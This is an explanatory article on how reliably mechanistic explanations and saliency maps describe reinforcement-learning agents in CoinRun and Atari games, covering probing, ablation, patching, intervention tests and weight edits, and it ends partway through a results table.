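# Reliability of mechanistic explanations of game-playing neural networks

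## Game-playing agents and how explanations of them are tested

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number when something good happens, and gradually changes to collect more. Researchers have long tested agents on games because games have built-in scores and can easily be run millions of times. The agents are usually neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions. Training sets the adjustable numbers in these chains, called weights. Nobody writes a rule for when to jump, so if the agent jumps into a pit, the mistake cannot be traced to a line of code.

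Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the rule behind an agent's behaviour by examining the inside of its network. A mechanistic explanation claims that a specific internal part computes something specific, such as the position of a coin, and that this causes some behaviour. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) count a network as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. An explanation that lets someone edit an agent successfully therefore meets this standard, even if nobody could have used it to predict what the agent does in a new kind of level.

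### Policy, value and channels

A typical game-playing agent computes two things from each screen image. Its policy gives every available action a probability, and the agent draws its next action from those probabilities. Its value function estimates the reward still to come. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the value of a situation s as an expected sum of discounted rewards:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

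Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. E means the average over everything that might happen while the agent follows its policy, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. With γ = 0.999, a coin that the agent is sure to reach in 500 steps counts for about 0.61 of a coin collected now.

Training adjusts the policy to make an action more probable if it turns out better than the value estimate, and less probable if it turns out worse. Suppose the estimate is 0.60 and the agent jumps. It receives no reward, but the estimate for the next screen is 0.80. The jump went better than expected by 0.999 × 0.80 − 0.60, or roughly 0.20, so training raises the probability of jumping on similar screens and also raises the old estimate slightly. Murphy calls this family of designs actor-critic, with the policy as the actor and the value function as the critic.

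Only the actor chooses actions, but it usually shares most of its network with the critic. Murphy describes the common design as a single network with two output heads, one producing a number for the value and the other a list of numbers for the policy. He also reports an argument for separate networks, which is that the two tasks need different features of the image. Anyone who finds a part of the network that changes the value estimate therefore still has to check whether it changes the actions.

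The network receives the screen as a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, a patch of weights perhaps three pixels wide, across this grid. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products to get one activation. The activations from one filter at all positions form a channel, a map with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. A layer has many filters, each producing one channel, and each filter in the next layer takes all of these channels as input. Early channels can respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to whole objects.

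Researchers call a channel a coin detector when it activates on coins and little else. The name describes what activates the channel, not what the rest of the network does with the signal. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in the field, suggests thinking of a network as sensory neurons, analysis and motor neurons, but warns that real layers mix them. A coin detector belongs at the sensory end, while the claim that the agent is pursuing the coin is about everything the network does with the signal after that.

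### Why the levels have to vary

An agent that always meets the same levels can get by on memorised button presses. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, using Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. In one experiment, they instead trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests on randomly chosen levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game. Searching for a coin detector inside such an agent may well be a waste of time, since nothing in its training required one.

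In Procgen, agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 varied levels before they did equally well on familiar and unfamiliar ones. Results were similar in CoinRun, an earlier running-and-jumping game from the same group. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) found substantial overfitting (good play on the training levels, worse play on new ones) with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and some even with 16,000.

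However, randomly generated levels differ only in the features that the generator varies. In every CoinRun level, the character starts at the far left, the coin is at the far right, and collecting it brings the only reward. The agents in one set each saw about two million different levels and never saw the coin anywhere else. Their test levels were new but came from the same generator, so they were within the training distribution, the range of situations an agent encounters in training. A level with the coin in the middle would be outside it, or off-distribution.

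### What an explanation can achieve

An explanation can describe what is visible inside the network, pass a test in which someone intervenes on the network, and forecast behaviour in a situation nobody has tried. These achievements are easy to confuse. "This channel is active wherever there is a coin" is a description. The explanation passes an intervention test if someone silences the channel and the agent's behaviour changes as the explanation implied. A forecast is made before the agent has played, for example that the agent will climb up to get a coin placed on a high ledge.

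Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort evidence in a similar way, using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Observation shows that an activation occurs together with a behaviour. Intervention shows that changing the activation changes the behaviour under the conditions tested, but not that this is *the* mechanism or that the result holds for new inputs. The top rung, the counterfactual, concerns what would have happened on the same input if the activation had been different, so even a correct answer does not predict what will happen on a new game level.

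Forecasts need their own measure. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose explanation utility, which is the rate at which people correctly predict the network's behaviour on held-out inputs with the explanation, minus the rate without it. The subtraction matters a lot for games because anyone who has watched a CoinRun agent for ten minutes can predict that it will run to the right, so making the same prediction adds nothing to an explanation's score.

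An explanation is faithful if it is true of the network, and complete if it leaves out nothing that affects the behaviour in question. Researchers don't always keep the two separate. Barez and colleagues note that a circuit (a set of connected parts) is often called faithful when it is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, which already requires a fair amount of completeness. Completeness is harder to achieve in practice. In their survey, they report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in behaviour, and that parts outside the circuit may handle edge cases, where a forecast would be most useful.

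### The tests

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to detect a concept, such as whether an enemy is near or which way the agent will move next. The simplest probe is a weighted sum of activations with a threshold. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the agent uses it, and Barez and colleagues give several reasons. The probe may rely on something that is only correlated with the concept. Later layers may never use the information, which can be left over from earlier processing. A powerful enough probe may also compute the concept itself from information that the network never combines. Researchers can partly guard against this by training the same probe on random labels and subtracting the accuracy it reaches there. For example, a probe could probably recover from many layers whether a level has a desert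 or a snow backdrop, though the agent may play identically in both.

Ablation removes part of a network to see what changes. The crude way is to set the part's activations to zero. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation and consider it slightly more principled to use the part's average activation over many inputs. With either method, the rest of the network may receive a combination of activations that never occurs in play. If the agent then plays worse, this shows only that the network was disrupted, not what the removed part does. One check is to remove random parts of the same size and compare how much worse the agent plays.

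Resampling eases this problem by replacing activations with ones the network computed on another input. When that input is carefully chosen, the method is called activation patching, although *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) uses that name for the whole family of methods, including zero and mean ablation. Suppose two screens are identical except that one contains a coin. The researcher runs the network on the coin screen and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on the screen without the coin, overwriting one channel with the saved values, and checks whether the output moves toward what the coin screen produced. Repeating this for each channel shows where information about the coin travels. The method detects only parts that respond to the difference between the two screens, so it misses a part that responds to the wall, which both screens contain. Heimersheim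 and Nanda also stress that patching results support no conclusions about inputs outside the tested set.

The direction of copying matters too. Copying from the empty screen into the coin screen shows which parts are necessary, because the behaviour breaks without them. Copying the other way shows which parts are sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Barez and colleagues express necessity and sufficiency as fractions, where M is some measure of the behaviour averaged over inputs:

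necessity = 1 − (M with the part removed) / (M intact)

sufficiency = (M with everything except the part removed) / (M intact)

A part can score high on one and zero on the other.

Editing a network's stored weights makes an intervention permanent, so researchers can run the edited agent through thousands of whole levels and count each type of failure. *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of a CoinRun agent, used such edits to blind the agent to chosen hazards. The agent collided with those hazards more often and otherwise played much as before, though the blindness was only partial. Such a specific effect is strong evidence about causes, although it was measured on levels that resemble the training levels.

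Steering means adding to an agent's activations, or setting them outright, while it plays. For example, a researcher might insert a false coin signal in the upper left of a channel and see whether the agent heads there. If it does, the signal can influence the behaviour, but the agent may not ordinarily depend on it, since a strong artificial push can exceed anything that happens in normal play. Steering can also fail for a concept that a probe reads accurately. Joshi and colleagues cite work on language models in which steering along such a probe's direction did not reliably change behaviour. They also cite a case closer to the problem of forecasting, in which ablating a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test set, but the circuit proved brittle once the inputs shifted.

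### Two invented examples

Take an invented agent that walks to whichever place in the level gets the highest score, and suppose its network computes the score like this:

score = 1 × (coin here) + 3 × (end wall here)

In a toy counterpart of CoinRun, the coin lies at the foot of the end wall in every training level. The network gives that spot a score of 4 and every other spot 0, so the agent goes there. When a researcher deletes the coin detector, the spot's score drops from 4 to 3, while deleting an unrelated channel changes nothing. The explanation "it values the coin" therefore passes its test, and it is correct in that the network does add a point for coins. But when someone moves the coin to a platform halfway along, the platform scores 1 and the wall scores 3, so the agent runs past the coin to the wall.

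The explanation was faithful but incomplete. The coin detector has a necessity of 1 − 3/4, or 0.25, so a researcher who attended to the size of the drop would have known that three quarters of the score came from somewhere else, but not from where. With the weights swapped, to 3 for the coin and 1 for the wall, deleting the coin detector still lowers the score, but the agent now goes for the displaced coin. Predicting the agent's behavior therefore depends on the ratio of the two weights, which the explanation "it values the coin" leaves out.

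Looking only at where the agent goes in training levels, and ignoring the scores, gives a different wrong impression, that neither detector matters. The end of the level still outscores everywhere else by 3 to 0 without the coin detector and by 1 to 0 without the wall detector, so the agent still goes there. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that all-or-nothing measures can make a real contributor look unimportant because removing it does not push the result across the threshold.

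The coin and the wall are correlated cues that occur together throughout training, so an agent can earn full reward by relying on either or any mixture of the two. Adding levels does not separate the cues if the level generator always produces them together. Joshi and colleagues make the general point with sentiment and topic in text. Testing whether one feature varies independently of the other requires a setting in which only one changes. For the toy agent, a single level with a displaced coin would be enough. Such a test is hard to think of beforehand because a real game may contain many features that always occur together, and nobody has a list of them.

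Redundancy leads to the opposite error. Suppose another invented agent has one detector for gaps in the floor and another for the red of lava, and either is enough to trigger a jump. During training, every gap has lava at the bottom. Removing either detector alone doesn't change when the agent jumps, so each has a necessity of 0, and a researcher who tests parts one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Yet each has a sufficiency of 1, and removing both stops the agent from jumping. If the network needed both signals at once to jump, the scores would be reversed. Barez and colleagues point out a similar problem with erasing information that a probe has found. Unchanged performance does not prove that the network wasn't using that information.

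Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup parts in language models that do little until another part fails, then take over much of its work. In one study, they made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect. Removing parts in pairs helps detect such backups, but a layer with 64 channels has 2,016 pairs, and more than two parts may be able to do the same work.

The toy detectors are interchangeable only when gaps and lava occur together. Over a dry pit, the lava detector does not respond, and an agent without its gap detector walks in. On a red carpet, the intact agent jumps even though there is nothing to jump over. Neither behaviour would have appeared in any number of training levels, and "removing the gap detector changes nothing" was correct for all of them.

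## Saliency maps of Atari agents

From about 2016, researchers often explained game-playing networks with saliency maps. A saliency map is a heat map of the screen, brightest where a change in the pixels would most alter the network's output. The agents mostly played games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. In Breakout, for example, the agent moves a paddle to bounce a ball that knocks bricks out of a wall. A saliency map identifies regions of the screen rather than parts of the network, so it is not itself a mechanistic explanation. Researchers nevertheless used the maps to support claims about what agents had learned, and others later tested some of those claims.

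### Three ways to compute a map

Many early Atari agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which have no separate policy. For each action a in situation s, a DQN estimates the future reward Q(s, a), and it takes the action with the highest estimate. Jacobian saliency, which Wang and colleagues brought to reinforcement learning in 2016, measures how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, write it as a derivative at the current screen s₀:

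w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s = s₀

Here w has one entry per pixel. If a pixel's entry is 0.3, brightening that pixel by a tiny amount ε raises Q by about 0.3ε. These maps are quick to compute but often hard to read. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) attributes this partly to the fact that changing the pixels in the direction of the derivative tends to produce images unlike any real screen.

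Their own method, perturbation saliency, blurs one small spot at a time and measures how much the policy changes. Let Iₜ be the screen at time t and A(Iₜ) a blurred copy of it. M(i, j) is a mask of numbers between 0 and 1, highest at pixel (i, j) and fading with distance. With ⊙ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication, the altered screen is:

Φ(Iₜ, i, j) = Iₜ ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(Iₜ) ⊙ M(i, j)

This screen is blurred around (i, j) and sharp elsewhere. The network then runs on both versions. Before producing probabilities, it computes one raw number per action, called a logit, and a higher logit makes an action more probable. The saliency of the spot is half the squared distance between the two lists of logits:

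S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖πᵤ(I₁:ₜ) − πᵤ(I′₁:ₜ)‖²

Here πᵤ stands for the logits, I₁:ₜ for the screens up to time t, and I′₁:ₜ for the same sequence with only the last screen blurred. Greydanus and colleagues centred the blur on every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 × 80 image, which takes 256 runs of the network per frame, and enlarged the resulting map to fit the screen. Using the value estimate instead of the logits gives a second map, for the critic.

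Suppose an agent has three actions with logits (2, 1, 0). Blurring one spot changes them to (1, 2, 0), which gives a saliency of ½(1 + 1 + 0) = 1, and the agent now favours the second action. Blurring another spot changes them to (3, 2, 1), which gives a saliency of ½(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5. The second spot appears brighter on the saliency map, but blurring it leaves the action probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

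Object saliency works with whole objects. Iyer and colleagues locate each object by matching small template pictures against the screen, paint it over with the background colour to get a new screen sₒ, and subtract:

w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a)

A positive w means the object's presence raises the estimated reward for the action, and a negative w means it lowers it.

### What researchers read into the maps

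Good Breakout agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces above the bricks and scores quickly. Greydanus and colleagues looked for signs of this in saliency videos. Before the tunnelling began, the critic's map was fairly blank. Twenty frames later, the far left of the wall lit up and stayed bright for the next 70 frames. They concluded that the agent enters and leaves a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. During training, the policy's map had come to highlight mainly the ball and paddle. Since the critic does not choose actions, its map is better evidence that the agent expected points from the tunnel than that it was aiming there.

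Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the saliency map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle, and did not highlight the ball. The researchers inferred that the agent was exploiting the game's determinism with a precise series of moves, and had overfit to this opponent. If so, it should do badly against a different opponent, but they reported no such match. The ball may also have had low saliency because the agent had a memory of earlier frames and the saliency method blurred only the latest one, so the network could have worked out the ball's position from the earlier frames.

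Greydanus and colleagues checked the method on agents with a known flaw. They trained agents to copy an expert player and added a hint at the top of each frame, a row of pixels encoding the expert's most likely action. Control agents saw random values there. Both kinds played at or above human level. The researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly showed which agents relied on the hints. When 31 students compared the two kinds of Breakout agent, 35.5 percent picked the control agent as the more robust after watching plain videos, and 58.1 percent did after watching videos with saliency. Maps can evidently expose reliance on an isolated cue, but Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in this case, where they had inserted the cue themselves.

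### Testing the claims by changing the game

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 of the papers, that rested on saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly have been tested, such as the claims that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy and that a racing agent "celebrates in advance" when it is about to reach its target.

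Two of the three supported claims came from Annasamy and Sycara (2019), who, unlike the others, altered the game. Their visualisations suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorising positions, so they added a pellet beside a route it knew. The agent ignored the pellet and carried on as in training. They also inverted the triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. The hypotheses were therefore somewhat useful for predicting play in a new situation.

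Atrey and colleagues recommend a standard form for such claims:

{concepts} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

For Breakout, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, and that this makes it move the paddle to hit the ball there. This can be tested by moving the tunnel, because the saliency should move with it if the claim is right.

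Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter set the game's internal state, such as the position of each object. The game then draws the altered scene with its usual graphics. By contrast, the blurs and painted-over objects used to make saliency maps change the picture without changing the game's state. The game might never draw such a picture, so the network's response to it may mean little. Atrey and colleagues applied all three kinds of saliency to agents trained with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm.

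**The Breakout tunnel.** The researchers shifted the bricks sideways. They also mirrored the bricks, both alone and together with the ball and paddle. Saliency on the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Mirroring the whole scene did not produce a mirrored saliency map. Saliency therefore depended heavily on the tunnel's position, which the claim that the agent aims at tunnels leaves out. The experiment did not measure where the agent sent the ball, so it does not show whether the agent would have aimed at the displaced tunnel.

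**The Amidar score.** Amidar resembles Pac-Man: the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to find its way, since the game is deterministic and a given score may correspond to a given point on a familiar route. Atrey and colleagues manipulated the display in four ways:

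- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- freezing it for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

Rewards differed from the original under all four manipulations, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course as in the original game. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in object saliency ranged from 0.041 for the frozen score to 0.274 for the resets. According to the main text, only one of these correlations is statistically significant, but by the p-values in the appendix, all are significant except the one for the frozen score. All of them are weak, since even the largest accounts for less than 8 percent of the variance. For perturbation saliency, the correlations were between −0.10 and −0.02.

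The saliency maps correctly identified the score as important, since altering it changed how the agent played. They did not show how the agent used the score, so they gave no basis for predicting which alterations would harm its play most. Learning this would require tracing the signal into the network, as researchers later did for a CoinRun agent by attributing its outputs to internal features.

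**Enemy distance.** Enemies in Amidar seemed to become more salient as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. In perturbation maps of ordinary play, closer enemies were somewhat more salient, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. But when the researchers moved the enemies, a significant correlation remained for only one of the five, at −0.13. For object saliency, all five correlations were within 0.07 of zero, and for Jacobian saliency there was no effect. The original pattern may have come from something that usually varies with distance in normal play, perhaps the enemy's location in the maze.

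These tests cover two games and one training algorithm, and Atrey and colleagues describe their choice of model as arbitrary. The tests also rely on the assumption that an agent should treat shifted or mirrored scenes alike because they mean the same thing in the game, but training doesn't guarantee that it will. A convolutional filter responds to a tunnel in much the same way wherever it is, but the later layers of these networks have separate weights for each position. If tunnels usually opened on one side during training, the agent may have learned to exploit them only there. A lopsided map would then be accurate, and the error would be in the general claim that people drew from it. Whether the map or the claim is wrong makes little difference when predicting how the agent will respond to a new tunnel.

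### Whether the maps reflect the network

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) tested whether saliency maps of DQN agents in four games reflect what the networks have learned. If they do, the maps should change drastically when random weights replace the learned ones. The researchers randomised one layer after another, starting with the output layer, which affects the agent's choice most directly. Maps made with Greydanus and colleagues' method depended surprisingly little on that layer. Huber and colleagues attributed this to the method's formula, which counts changes in every action's output, including general rises across actions that don't affect the choice. When they scored only the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the learned weights.

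They also ran an insertion test, which starts with a fully hidden screen and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, the most salient first. If the map is right, the network's output for the action it originally chose should recover quickly. No method did well in every version of the test. Maps made by blacking out parts of the screen scored well if the test also hid pixels with black, but poorly if it used random noise. When the test used noise and measured recovery by how strongly the agent preferred its original action, random maps slightly outscored every method in Frostbite and Space Invaders. This was no longer true once the researchers changed the colour or noise used to make the maps. A saliency map may therefore describe how the agent reacts to one way of hiding parts of the screen, which need not resemble anything that happens in the game.

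### Predicting the next move

Even a faithful map is of little use for forecasting if it doesn't improve people's predictions. Iyer and colleagues tested this with 40 people, who watched short clips of Ms. Pac-Man that stopped just before a crucial move. Half then saw three screenshots of the final moments, half saw three object saliency maps, and everyone predicted which direction Ms. Pac-Man would move. The saliency group was right 58.0 percent of the time and the screenshot group 56.5 percent, which was not a significant difference. By Barez and colleagues' measure of explanation utility, the gain was 1.5 percentage points. The comparison slightly disadvantaged the maps because they replaced the screenshots, and so left out the walls and the identity of the objects.

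The results differed a lot between clips. In one, 75 percent of the screenshot group expected Pac-Man to turn left for a cherry, while 60 percent of the saliency group correctly predicted that it would continue down towards some pellets. In another clip, the screenshot group did significantly better. Saliency maps can evidently help in some situations and harm in others, even when their average effect is close to zero.

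Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, ran a stricter test. They recruited 124 people with no background in AI and built a small strategy game in which the agent had to choose one of four quadrants to attack. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice before seeing the explanation, so an explanation could help only if they learned something from it about the agent that applied to later decisions. One group saw just the play, and the others also saw saliency maps, bars showing the different kinds of reward the agent expected, or both.

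None of the groups improved over time. When the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did worse than random guessing. At three other decisions, accuracy was lowest among people with both explanations and highest among people with neither. Some of those with both tried to account for everything they had seen, while the others used simple rules such as attacking the weakest enemy. Anderson and colleagues did not calculate an overall accuracy across decisions, because they thought opposite effects would cancel out.

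Yet at the end of the session, participants who had seen both explanations gave significantly better descriptions of how the agent worked than those who had seen neither. They had learned something true about the agent, such as that it chose actions to maximise its future score, but had not become reliably better at predicting its next action.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still often evaluate saliency maps by hiding and revealing pixels. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, trained a separate network, VisionMask, to draw maps for a given agent. When a Ms. Pac-Man agent could see only the highlighted parts of the screen, it chose its original action 98.7 percent of the time, compared with 46.1 percent for Greydanus and colleagues' maps. The high score is less impressive because VisionMask was trained to produce masks that preserve the agent's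 action. The team also edited a few example screens. In Super Mario Bros, erasing a highlighted Piranha Plant changed the agent's action from moving left to jumping right. This edit directly tests whether the plant affected the agent's choice, but only on one screen. In a survey of 63 people, over 89 percent said the maps helped them understand the agent, but the survey did not ask them to predict its actions.

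*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a study in which agents' saliency maps came to resemble human visual attention as training progressed. This resemblance makes the maps plausible to people, but does not establish that agents and people use the highlighted objects in the same way. Some researchers still rely on the maps alone. In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandey (2025) concluded from heat maps that a curiosity-driven CoinRun agent focused on platform edges and collectibles, but did not alter the game to check. The agents trained on only ten levels, which they could have memorised.

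Some researchers now test their claims by intervention. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) did so in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in response to Atrey and colleagues' criticism. They added up saliency over whole objects and tracked each object's share during training, with ten agents for each of four algorithms. In Breakout, the bricks ended up with about 60 percent of the saliency for DQN and its variant QR-DQN, but only about 20 percent for the actor-critic algorithms A2C and PPO. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their reward, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

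In a version of Pong with two balls, agents mostly went for whichever ball had the higher saliency, even after the balls swapped colours. When agents were trained with a second ball that brought no reward, that ball still had some saliency and, as this suggested, the agents sometimes played it.

Here saliency measured on ordinary screens indicated which agents would fail on altered ones. This is useful, but it doesn't predict what the agents would do instead. The 40 agents also amount to fewer than 40 independent cases. DQN and QR-DQN are closely related and differ from A2C and PPO in many ways besides their saliency, so the same prediction could have been made from the algorithm alone. Beylier and colleagues also had to list the objects beforehand, and they acknowledge that the method may miss relations such as distance or velocity.

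Maier and colleagues argue that the field still lacks a ground truth to check saliency against. They rebuilt the Atari console in software that gradients can pass through, so researchers can compare an attribution with a fully known mechanism. They demonstrated this on the path from the joystick to the screen. But only the console's mechanism is known, and a trained agent playing on it is no easier to understand than before.

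*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) evaluates forecasts of agents in the open-world game Crafter that have different habits, such as seeking diamonds or not attacking monsters. A language model reads a written explanation of an agent and predicts its decision in a state the explanation did not cover. The explanation's score is how often the prediction is right. This method can replace panels of human participants, and it tests forecasting much more directly than uncovering pixels does. But an unseen state can still lie well within the training distribution, so a high score would not guarantee a correct prediction for a change such as a displaced tunnel.

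## Object detectors in a CoinRun agent and the weight edits that tested them

Saliency maps of an Amidar agent showed that the score display mattered, but not how the network used it. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the hidden layers of a CoinRun agent. They identified channels that respond to objects such as coins and buzzsaws and calculated how much each contributes to the value estimate. Then they edited the weights to remove some of these detectors.

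### The game and the network

A CoinRun level contains platforms, walls, boxes and chasms. The character has to avoid stationary buzzsaws, enemies that move left and right, and lava. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the level generator randomly picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear.

The network receives a 64 × 64 pixel image centred on the character. Two small squares in the top left corner show the character's horizontal and vertical velocity as shades of grey. The agent has no memory of earlier frames, so it needs these squares to tell whether the character is rising or falling. The coin brings the only reward, so the value estimate is roughly the probability of finishing the level, discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step.

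Hilton and colleagues trained the agent for about 2 billion steps, using a network they had designed to be easier to interpret. Using 5 convolutional layers instead of 12 seemed to help most. This concentrated the object detectors in the third layer, which has 32 channels, instead of scattering them over several layers among less recognisable features. Their success therefore depended partly on the choice of network, and might be harder to repeat on an agent built only for performance.

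### From channels to named features

To find the detectors, the researchers collected a few thousand screens and recorded the third layer's activations. They arranged these in a table X with one row for each position on each screen and one column for each of the 32 channels. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates such a table as a product of two smaller ones:

X ≈ W H

Each row of H is a feature, which combines the 32 channels in fixed proportions, and W gives the strength of each feature at each position. If there were only two channels, a feature with proportions (2, 1) would have strength 3 at a position with activations (6, 3). No entry in either matrix may be negative, so features cannot cancel each other out. Most of the features here consisted almost entirely of one channel.

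The researchers then looked at the patches of screen where each feature was strongest and labelled the feature by hand. Their labels for 16 features included "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "left end of platform". Such labels can mislead because the strongest examples may not be typical. One feature's strongest examples all contained buzzsaws, but it often responded to platforms without buzzsaws. The coin feature also responded strongly to the velocity square when the character was running right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the screen, so later layers can separate the two signals by position. Removing the coin feature would therefore also remove some information about the character's speed.

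To find out whether the rest of the network uses a feature, Hilton and colleagues turned to attribution, which divides the value estimate among the activations. Let A be the third layer's activations on the current screen, and F the remainder of the network, from that layer to the value estimate. The method, integrated gradients, scales the activations up from zero to A and averages the slope of F along the way:

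attribution = A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA) dα

The entries add up to F(A) − F(0), the difference between the current value estimate and the estimate when every activation in the layer is zero. Averaging the slope matters when an activation's effect saturates. Suppose the estimate rises by 0.4 as one activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, and the activation is currently 2. The slope at 2 is zero, so multiplying the activation by the current slope would give an attribution of zero. The average slope between 0 and 2 is 0.2, and 2 × 0.2 gives the correct 0.4.

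Applying NMF to attributions instead of activations picked out features that were visible and also affected the value estimate. On one screen, four features were enough to pick out buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and a mixture of the character and enemies moving right. As one would expect, attribution was usually positive for coins and negative for hazards.

There were exceptions, such as the buzzsaw feature, which on the same screen had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution right next to it. Hilton and colleagues' best guess was that correlated cues were responsible. For example, they noted that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network can add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. As with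 the invented coin-and-wall agent, the difference shows only when one cue appears without the other. On a screen with a coin and no wall, the first network's estimate rises by 1 point and the second's by 3.

In this simple case, applying attribution to the value estimate would show which of the two networks a researcher had, but the policy may weigh the coin and the wall differently. *200 COP in MI* credits the CoinRun study with significant progress, but lists as an open problem whether its techniques could predict that such agents ignore a coin moved away from the end of the level.

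### Failures and false detections

The trained agent failed about 1 level in 200. Hilton and colleagues stepped through some of these failures with their interface, which displays the attributions over each frame, and could usually work out why the agent had failed. In one case, a moving enemy briefly covered a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid it. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, which made it step off a box onto an enemy. In a third, the platform it was going to land on had dropped below the edge of the screen. Unlucky draws from the policy's action probabilities often contributed too.

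The researchers call these examples cherry-picked, and the explanations were made after the fact. The hidden buzzsaw example does suggest a prediction that the agent will tend to hit hazards that go out of sight at the wrong moment. But this prediction follows from the agent's lack of memory, which can be seen from the network's design without finding any features.

The features were more useful for explaining errors in the value estimate. The researchers searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the estimate implied, and found two cases that they call hallucinations. In one, the estimate rose from 95 to 98 percent for a single step because the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown background shape that happened to be next to a wall. In the other, the estimate fell from 94 to 85 percent when the buzzsaw feature responded to the character, which was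 grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background. A real buzzsaw was also on screen, but most of the effect came from the character.

Both errors were too brief to affect what the agent did. They suggest that the detectors rely on small patterns of colour, and pasting the same shapes into other screens would be an easy test of this. But on the frame with the false buzzsaw, most features had both large positive and large negative attributions, and a significant part of the total attribution lay outside the named features. Hilton and colleagues had no good explanation for this. Attribution was therefore hardest to interpret on an unusual screen, where a forecast would have been most useful.

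### Removing a detector from the weights

To test the features on behaviour, the researchers edited the network to ignore one feature at a time. Let v be the feature's recipe, a list of 32 numbers. They built the matrix

P = I − v vᵀ / ‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves activations unchanged, and the second term subtracts whatever part of them lies along v. They then multiplied the weights of the next layer by P, so that this layer no longer receives the feature at any position. With two channels, v = (1, 0) and activations (5, 2), the next layer computes its output as if it had received (0, 2). Because the real recipes were nearly single channels, the edit amounts to permanently setting about one channel of the 32 to zero. Both the policy and the value function depend on this layer, so the edit affects the agent's actions as well as its value estimate.

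Each agent then played 10,000 levels. The researchers recorded the share of levels it failed, according to what it had collided with:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
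| Unedited, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

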